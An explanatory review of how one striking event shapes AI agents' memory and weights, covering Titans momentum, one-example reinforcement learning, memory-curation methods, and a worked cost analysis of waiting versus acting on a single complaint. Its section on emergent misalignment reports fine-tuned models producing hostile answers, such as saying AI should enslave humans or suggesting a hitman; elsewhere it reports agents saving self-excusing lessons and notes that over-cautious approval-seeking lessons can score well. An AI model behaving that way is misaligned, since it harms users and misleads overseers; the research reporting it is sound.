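Suppose the memory is a single number that starts at 0, with θ at 0.1, η at 0.5 and α at 0.1, and a surprising input arrives with a value of 10. The gradient is 2 × (0 − 10) = −20, so *S* becomes 2 and the memory goes from 0 to 2. If the next input is unrelated to this memory, its gradient is zero, so *S* halves to 1 and the memory becomes 0.9 × 2 + 1 = 2.8. If the next input instead has the same key and a value of 0, the gradient is 4, so *S* becomes 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the memory becomes 2.4.

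| Inputs since the surprise | Memory if they are unrelated | Memory if they contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.80 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 3.02 | 1.98 |
| 3 | 2.97 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 2.58 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 1.57 | −0.08 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

Momentum makes the memory grow after the event in both cases. The memory then fades slowly if later inputs are unrelated to it, as calendar bookings would be to the furious exchange, and quickly if they contradict it, as calm exchanges about client reports would. A real module stores many memories in the same weights, so even unrelated inputs can damage existing memories.

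According to Google Research's *Titans + MIRAS*, momentum lets the module capture relevant information that follows a surprise, even if that information isn't surprising itself. The equations only partly support this, because momentum reapplies the earlier gradient but doesn't give the next input's own gradient any extra weight.

### What run-time memories can do so far

Behrouz and colleagues tested models with up to 760 million parameters, which is small by current standards. In one test, the models had to find a detail hidden in about 16,000 tokens of text. The memory module alone succeeded 80.2% of the time, while three earlier designs did so at most 5.4% of the time. Removing momentum lowered accuracy on long inputs from 92.7% to 87.1%, and removing the forgetting gate lowered it to 85.6%.

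*Titans Revisited* (Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri, 2025), an independent reimplementation, had mixed results. The memory improved film recommendations compared with the same model without it, but an older system still did slightly better. The researchers also froze the rest of a trained model and let only the memory learn from new articles. Performance had barely changed after 50 passes through the data, and then it slowly got worse. The frozen parts may not have been able to use what the memory stored.

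*Decision Titan* (Waide and Lieck, 2026) tested how long an agent's memory lasts. The agent received a series of instructions, waited, and then had to repeat them in order. When the wait was about 50 steps, all five training runs succeeded with momentum and none did without it. When it was about 100 steps, two of the five runs with momentum succeeded.

In one successful run, the forgetting gate stayed near 0.3, so forgetting alone would have left only 0.06% of the original write after 21 updates. But η was about 0.95, and momentum kept adding to the memory. By the arithmetic used above, with unrelated inputs in between, the memory would be about 1.3 times its original size after the same 21 updates. A surprise can therefore persist despite strong forgetting if the agent has learned to retain its momentum.

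Later researchers have tried to control what models retain. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, combine blocks that update at different speeds, so that fast ones adapt and soon forget while slow ones retain knowledge. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes methods that update some of a language model's existing layers instead of adding a module. Kim and Kothari (2026), in *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, trained models to answer questions about events at least 4,096 tokens earlier. If a key had moved from the pantry to the bedroom, the correct answer was the bedroom, so the models had to revise facts as well as keep them. This training raised one model's score on a long-text reasoning test from 25.6% to 31.1%, but the model still scored only 19.6% on the longest texts.

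These run-time changes usually last for one stream of input. Kim and Kothari distinguish the *fast weights* that store the current sequence from the *slow* parameters, which stay fixed while the model is in use. Waide and Lieck reset the memory at the start of every episode. An assistant with this kind of memory would lose the furious exchange when the session ended unless its designers saved the memory's state.

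### One problem and more than a million attempts

Changes to the slow parameters last, and in one sense they can come from a single example. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on one problem about wind pressure on a sail. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 74.0%. Training on 1,209 problems raised it only slightly more, to 75.2%.

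However, the model was trained on this problem far more than once. Wang and colleagues filled each training batch with 128 copies of it, and the model wrote eight answers to each copy, so every step used 1,024 attempts. Training ran for well over 1,000 steps. Before step 100, the model could already solve the problem almost every time, but its scores on other problems kept rising for many hundreds of steps. After about 1,400 steps, its reasoning on the sail problem turned into multilingual gibberish, while its answers to test problems remained readable and accurate.

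The problem's content apparently contributed little. The untrained model could already do all the important steps, and the official answer, 12.8, was slightly wrong (the correct value rounds to 12.7). Training that rewarded only varied output, not correctness, raised the score to 63.4%. Some of the improvement also came from fixing the format of answers. The training seems mostly to have brought out abilities the model already had. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained much less from the same problem, rising from 40.8% to 45.8%.

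*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. A problem written to combine several subjects worked even better. A single example can have broad effects, but in these experiments researchers selected it for that purpose and trained on it heavily.

### When bad code changes a model's character

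Narrow training can also change behaviour unrelated to the task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a selected set of ordinary questions, compared with 0% before the training. With GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50%. Harmful answers from affected models included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that someone tired of their husband hire a hitman.

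Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*. Training on secure code didn't cause it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for flaws, for instance to teach a class. The effect therefore seems to depend more on what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions than on the code itself. Other researchers produced it with bad medical, risky financial and reckless sports advice, at rates of up to 40%.

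There doesn't seem to be an agreed minimum number of examples needed to change a model. When Betley and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on either insecure or secure code, the two sets of models began to differ in alignment after about 40 training steps, each of which processes a batch of examples. Counting examples can be misleading, because other features of the training also change the result. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that reformatting prompts without changing their content could greatly affect how well the data induced misalignment. In most cases in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), misalignment rose as the model's error on the training data fell.

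Many models resist the effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models and reported that larger models were more susceptible. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models with 13 datasets and found large differences but no clear link to size. It also warned that the measured rate depends on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned.

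The studies also disagree about prevention. Betley and colleagues doubted that stopping early would help, because the model was still getting better at its coding task when misalignment appeared. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, stopping early avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. Where developers couldn't stop early, a lower learning rate removed about three-quarters of the misalignment. Both findings can be true, since stopping early can prevent misalignment but leave the model slightly less skilled.

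Misalignment can be reversed, but the repair may not last. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, but this effect depended partly on surface features of the data. With those features evened out, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. These reversals are evidence against the idea that learning from bad examples permanently changes a model's character.

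### Predicting which traits will shift

Such broad effects may occur because a model already represents traits like malice or flattery internally, and training can strengthen a whole trait at once. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), fine-tuning on insecure code shifts the model along an existing "evil" direction because this reduces the training error more efficiently than learning only to write insecure code.

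Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) explains how to find such directions, called persona vectors, by comparing a model's activations when it shows a trait with its activations when it doesn't. Dabas and colleagues did much the same for impatience. Adding the vector to a model's activations strengthens the trait, which is evidence that the vector helps cause the behaviour.

Developers can also use the vectors to check data before training on it. They run each example through the model and measure how strongly it activates a persona vector. From this they calculate a *projection difference*, an estimate of how much training on the example would strengthen the trait. Anthropic tested the estimate on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with language models. Models trained on high-scoring conversations showed more of the trait than models trained on random ones, while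 low-scoring conversations usually had the opposite effect. The pattern remained after a language model removed conversations that openly displayed the trait.

Some of the warning signs were hard for people to spot. Requests for romantic or sexual roleplay activated the flattery vector, and answers to vague questions encouraged the model to make things up. So a conversation's risk can have little to do with how dramatic it looks. But Anthropic checked the predictions by training on groups of conversations, so the results don't show how much any single conversation would change a model.

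Developers can subtract a persona vector after training to reverse an unwanted change, but this made the models less capable. Adding the vector *during* training and removing it afterwards limited unwanted changes with little or no loss of ability. While the vector is added, the training data puts less pressure on the model to develop the trait itself. However, Anthropic used two fairly small open models, and *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that a trait's vector changes with the role a model is playing. Predictions based on a model's normal assistant role may be less reliable in other roles.

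### From a conversation to the weights

None of these experiments trained a model once on one dramatic conversation. The sail problem produced more than a million attempts, and the insecure code came in thousands of examples that all showed the same behavior. In a dataset of 6,000 exchanges, the furious one would make up less than 0.02%, and most of the ordinary ones would counteract its influence.

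The exchange with the furious colleague also differs from the examples that led to emergent misalignment, which showed an assistant behaving badly, because here the user was the angry one. Fine-tuning usually teaches a model to imitate the assistant's replies. If the assistant apologised at length, repeated training on that exchange might make the model more apologetic, but there's no obvious reason it would make the model angry.

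Most deployed models don't train on conversations as they happen. *Nested Learning* calls language models "largely static" after deployment, and *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the usual deployed model as fixed and gaining nothing from use. A company can collect conversations and train a later version on them, but the furious exchange would then be one of a great many.

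Some methods from 2026 update a model's weights with what it encounters in use. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains the model on raw conversations, without ratings or separate rewards, by using the fact that a model often gives a better answer once it has seen the user's next message. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) writes each new context into the weights as it arrives, and the model learns to choose which parts of itself to update. By contrast, *Learning on the Job* (2026) keeps the weights frozen while agents learn from feedback in use.

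These papers propose methods and don't describe a widely used product that updates its weights after every conversation, though a company could have started doing so without publishing it. A single event would pose a greater risk if each user had a separate model, which *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* presents as a possible use. The furious exchange would then be one of 201 instead of one of millions, and a system that updated after every conversation would learn from it before seeing the calm ones that followed.

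*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) addresses a related problem. One message from a user may justify no lasting change, or several that apply in different situations. The paper proposes selective updates that limit each change to the situations where it applies. After the colleague's message, the assistant would learn to get approval before sending drafts to clients, and its work on spreadsheets would stay the same.

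## Which changes to memory reduce the skew, and what do they cost?

Damage to a model's weights is hard to find and undo, so most remedies act earlier, when an agent writes a lesson, merges it with others, decides what to keep or retrieves something for a new task. Prioritised replay can cancel a known bias with importance-sampling weights, but no correction this exact exists for written memory. Researchers have mostly judged the remedies by average performance, which can improve even if the agent still overreacts to one striking event.

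### Checking lessons before saving them

*Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a *self-confirmation trap*, in which an agent makes a mistake and then saves a lesson that endorses or excuses it. In the paper's example, an agent tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the airline's rules forbid, and the payment fails. The agent decides that it did the steps in the wrong order, and saves advice to reorder them and try again. An accurate note that the payment had failed would not be a trap.

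The Execute-Distill-Verify (EDV) method divides the work among three models. Two of them each attempt the task twice, without seeing each other's work. The third compares the four attempts and proposes one to three lessons. The first two then vote separately on each lesson, and the software saves only those that both approve.

Comparing four attempts should also make luck easier to recognize, since a fluke in one attempt can be compared with three attempts without it. But this only works if the agent can start the same task again, which it can do with a simulated customer but not after the furious exchange with a real colleague.

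Zhu and colleagues tested EDV on τ²-bench, where agents serve simulated airline, retail and telecoms customers under company rules. The last two columns of the table cover retail tasks only.

| Method | Success on tasks used to build the memory | Success on new tasks | Lessons that were traps | Tokens used to build the memory (self-reflection = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 76.4% | 76.4% | – | 0 |
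| Self-reflection on one attempt | 77.7% | 76.5% | 22% | 1.00 |
| ReasoningBank | 79.0% | 77.9% | 16% | 1.10 |
| ReasoningBank, comparing four attempts | 82.3% | 81.1% | 11% | 1.63 |
| EDV | 86.6% | 85.1% | 5% | 1.85 |

Building EDV's memory took 85% more tokens than plain self-reflection, but agents that used it on the retail tasks needed 21% fewer tokens than agents with no memory. EDV beat self-reflection by 5.7 points on those tasks, and only 1.5 of those points came from adding the vote.

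The vote also rejects some correct lessons. In one pool, 80% of the proposed lessons were correct. Out of every 100 such lessons, the vote would keep about 66 of the 80 correct ones and two of the 20 wrong ones. One reviewer alone approved 40% of the wrong lessons and the other 32%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would approve about 13% of the wrong lessons, and the actual figure was 12%. The two models' mistakes were apparently unrelated, unlike those of the models in the regrading experiment described earlier, but Zhu and colleagues don't report the size of the pool, so the close match could be chance.

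They also tested a selected set of retail tasks in which the agent had retrieved a trap, and it repeated the mistake in 50% of 60 runs. Removing the lesson cut that rate to 30% and raised task success from 40% to 55%. Correcting the lesson helped more, cutting the rate to 20% and raising success to 65%.

EDV freezes the memory before testing, so the results don't show how well it would work for an agent that keeps learning. Changing the instructions for writing lessons, as in the experiment on lucky and unlucky outcomes, takes far fewer resources and needs no repeated attempts.

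### Waiting for an experience to recur

A memory system can also wait to write general statements until it has seen several similar events. *RecMem* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) stores each exchange word for word, along with its embedding. A language model summarises an exchange only if the store already holds at least five similar ones, or four in longer, task-focused work. The model then returns to the original text to save facts that the summary left out.

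Under this rule, a single angry exchange could not produce a general statement about the colleague. The protection is weaker once a summary exists, because RecMem merges a new exchange directly into any summary that closely resembles it. If the angry exchange were the last of the eight about clients, a summary of the earlier ones would probably exist, and the model would immediately rewrite it to include the outburst.

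Waiting to call a language model saves money because it uses fewer tokens. On LoCoMo, RecMem used about 193,000 tokens per conversation to build its memory, compared with 1.52 million for Mem0, which calls a language model for every exchange. RecMem answered 81.1% of questions correctly, compared with 68.8% for the best rival memory system and 84.2% when the model was given the whole conversation. On the much longer conversations of LongMemEval-S, RecMem scored 76.8%, compared with 66.2% when the model was given the whole conversation.

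The original exchanges contributed much more to this accuracy than the summaries did. Removing the exchanges lowered the LoCoMo score to 51.9%, while removing the summaries lowered it only to 79.9%. This fits the earlier finding that agents often do better with records of episodes than with lessons.

Dai and colleagues admit that recurrence is a poor guide to rare but vital events, such as a safety instruction given only once. RecMem keeps the instruction's text and can retrieve it, but it doesn't extract a fact from it or connect it with related exchanges. If the colleague once said calmly that nothing should go to a certain client without approval, the assistant would see this only when a new request resembled that exchange closely enough. Dai and colleagues suggest adding a signal that promotes rare, valuable events, but it would have to distinguish them from merely dramatic ones, which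 is the original problem.

### Citations and probation periods

Du describes another safeguard, *reflection grounding*, which requires an agent to cite specific episodes for each reflection. To save "this service is unreliable", an agent might have to cite three failures, so the furious exchange alone would not be enough. Du reports no test of the idea and warns that the cited episodes may be unrepresentative. A citation should also give the number of attempts, because three failures in five attempts are much stronger evidence of unreliability than three in 500.

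The agent could also treat each new lesson as tentative at first, applying it only to tasks like the original one and deleting it unless later episodes support it. This too is a proposal, although one tested rule for deleting records is similar.

### When agents copy their own records

That rule comes from *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, in which Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that retrieve similar past tasks as examples. One writes code to answer questions about health records, one plans a car's path and one identifies attacks on a network. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output. Xiong and colleagues call this *experience-following*. It spreads errors as well as good solutions, because an agent that copies a mistake may save the result as another example.

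The table shows how often the agents succeeded under different rules for saving and deleting records, mostly with GPT-4o mini.

| What the memory holds | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 100 to 180 starting records | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every new record as well | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| New records that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
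| New records that pass a check against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, after deleting records with poor histories | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

The deletion rule in the last row deletes a record if the tasks that used it went badly on average, but only after the agent has retrieved it a minimum number of times. The minimum prevents a useful record from being deleted because of one unlucky result. In the conference version of the study, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) note that an agent gets these later results without extra work as it does its tasks.

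But deletion by history needs a reliable judge. When a language model judged the results instead, deletion lowered success from 60.7% to 53.1% on network attacks and from 37.0% to 34.0% on driving. Real agents often have no right answer to check against, so their results may be closer to these.

Such a rule could also miss a lesson that makes an agent too cautious. If a lesson leads the agent to ask for approval before doing anything, the agent's tasks will nearly always succeed, and the lesson will score well. To catch this, the score would also have to count the delays caused by waiting for approval.

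Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting records that the agent had rarely retrieved in the recent past. With the strict check, this shrank the stores by 60% to 83% and lowered success by at most 1.5 points. However, the deleted records could include warnings about rare disasters, and losing them would barely change an average over a thousand or more tasks.

### Deciding what to keep

*Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Reddy, 2026) compared retention rules on the household tasks of ALFWorld. Most rules could keep up to 50 records. Two rules scored each record on features such as success, age, use and similarity to other records, then deleted the lowest-scoring records. On ordinary tasks, the choice of rule hardly mattered. Agents with no memory completed 86 of 100 tasks on average, while agents using any of the main rules, including first-in, first-out and keeping everything,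 completed between 96 and 97.5.

Reddy then added three fake records of failure for every real record. A first-in, first-out store of 50 records would hold only about 12 real ones. The share of retrieved records that were relevant successes fell from 15.8% to 3.8% with the first-in, first-out rule, and from 20.2% to 12.4% when the agent kept everything. With the better of the two scoring rules, the share barely changed, from 16.9% to 16.6%.

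The agents still completed 94, 95 and 97 of 100 tasks respectively, and these differences could easily be chance. A strong model apparently completed most tasks even with poor examples. The test also favoured the scoring rules, because the fake records were failures and the rules could penalise failure. Reddy therefore recommends the simplest rule that works, unless the agent's records are demonstrably noisy.

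Choosing memories by recency or by a model's importance ratings did badly in a different test. In *Learning What to Remember*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents room for only 128 tokens of LoCoMo conversations. Keeping the most recent material preserved about 10% of the evidence needed to answer the questions. Using the Generative Agents score, with importance ratings from a language model, also preserved about 10%. A small network trained on which memories had proved useful preserved 56%. Kang and colleagues explain that the language model gave high ratings to noteworthy things, such as emotional events, which often had nothing to do with the questions.

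The trained network needed examples with the useful evidence already marked. It could also use the current question when choosing what to keep, so the test partly measured retrieval. An agent often has to choose before it knows what it will need. In small artificial problems with six memories and room for three, a rule that made the best possible choice for each step was optimal while needs stayed the same. When needs changed over time, that rule fell 31.5% short of the best possible result because it discarded memories that became useful later, while a trained rule fell 10.1% short.

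### Changing what the agent retrieves

Better scoring at retrieval has brought modest gains at most. *Measure Before You Manage* compared five ways of fitting a coding agent's memory under a cap, plus a version with no cap. The adapted Generative Agents score did not clearly reduce repeated tool calls, and it made runs 67 seconds longer on average than first-in, first-out did. Another method, which compressed different kinds of material in different ways, reduced repeated calls by 1.6 per task on the tasks the researchers used to develop it. On eight new tasks, the average reduction was only 0.5, and six of the eight showed no difference.

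*Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents REALM, a system that stores memories as a network of links. After REALM answers a question, a model decides which links between the retrieved memories to add, strengthen or weaken. This step raised accuracy by 2.0 points on LoCoMo and 2.1 on LongMemEval, but the model has to do extra work after every question. Shuffling the order of the LoCoMo questions made little difference, which is some evidence against a strong recency effect.

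The formula for strengthening a link could still let one event count for a lot:

new weight = old weight + c × (1 − old weight)

Here *c* is the model's confidence in its decision, from 0 to 1. The formula is the recency-weighted average from earlier, with confidence as the step size. If *c* is 0.9, a link with a weight of 0.2 rises to 0.92 after a single retrieval. Song and colleagues intended the formula to protect the network from isolated retrievals, but it gives little protection when the model is confident and wrong. They did not test vivid or one-off events.

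A more direct approach is to measure how each memory changes the answer. Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, estimates this effect for candidate memories and selects those that help. In a test that included deliberately harmful memories, the method balanced good answers and resistance to misleading memories better than ordinary search did. The method is close to the with-and-without comparison that defines memory bias, but it can take much more computation. An agent that tested five memories by leaving each one out in turn would produce six answers instead of one.

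### One fluke or one real disaster

Several of these remedies make an agent wait for more evidence. If a rule is strict enough to make the agent ignore a single fluke, it will also delay learning from a real disaster that has happened only once.

Suppose an assistant sends a draft to a client on behalf of each of 1,000 colleagues, without their approval. One hundred of them mind this and always complain. The other 900 don't mind, but 5% of them complain anyway because they are having a bad day. The assistant gets 145 complaints, 45 of them from colleagues who don't normally mind.

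If the agent saves a lesson after one complaint, it will needlessly ask the 45 colleagues whose complaints were flukes for approval from then on. If it waits for a second complaint, it will send all 145 colleagues another unapproved draft, and about 102 will complain again, only two of them by fluke. Waiting therefore spares 43 colleagues a needless rule but leads to about 102 more complaints.

With the penalties used earlier, 1 point for a needless request and 50 for a bad draft, the extra complaints add 5,100 points. Waiting is better only if each needless rule would otherwise have led to at least about 119 requests. If a complaint counted for 1 point, three requests would be enough. If the mistake were more like deleting a company's database and counted for 5,000 points, it would take almost 12,000. The threshold also depends on how common real problems are. If only 10 of the 1,000 colleagues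 really minded, it would fall from about 119 to about 13.

Waiting therefore suits tasks where failures are frequent, do little harm and are often due to chance, such as web searches that sometimes time out. Acting on a single event makes sense if a repeat would be severe or irreversible. Du contrasts a medical agent, for which missing one mention of a drug allergy could be fatal, with a casual chatbot, for which some forgetting is acceptable. One agent may need both standards. In Du's example, a financial adviser must remember disclosures that regulators require almost perfectly but can forget small talk.

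An agent can sometimes avoid the choice by getting better evidence with little effort. After the first complaint, the assistant could ask the colleague whether they want to approve drafts in future. After a tool fails, the assistant may be able to try it again somewhere that a second failure would do no harm.
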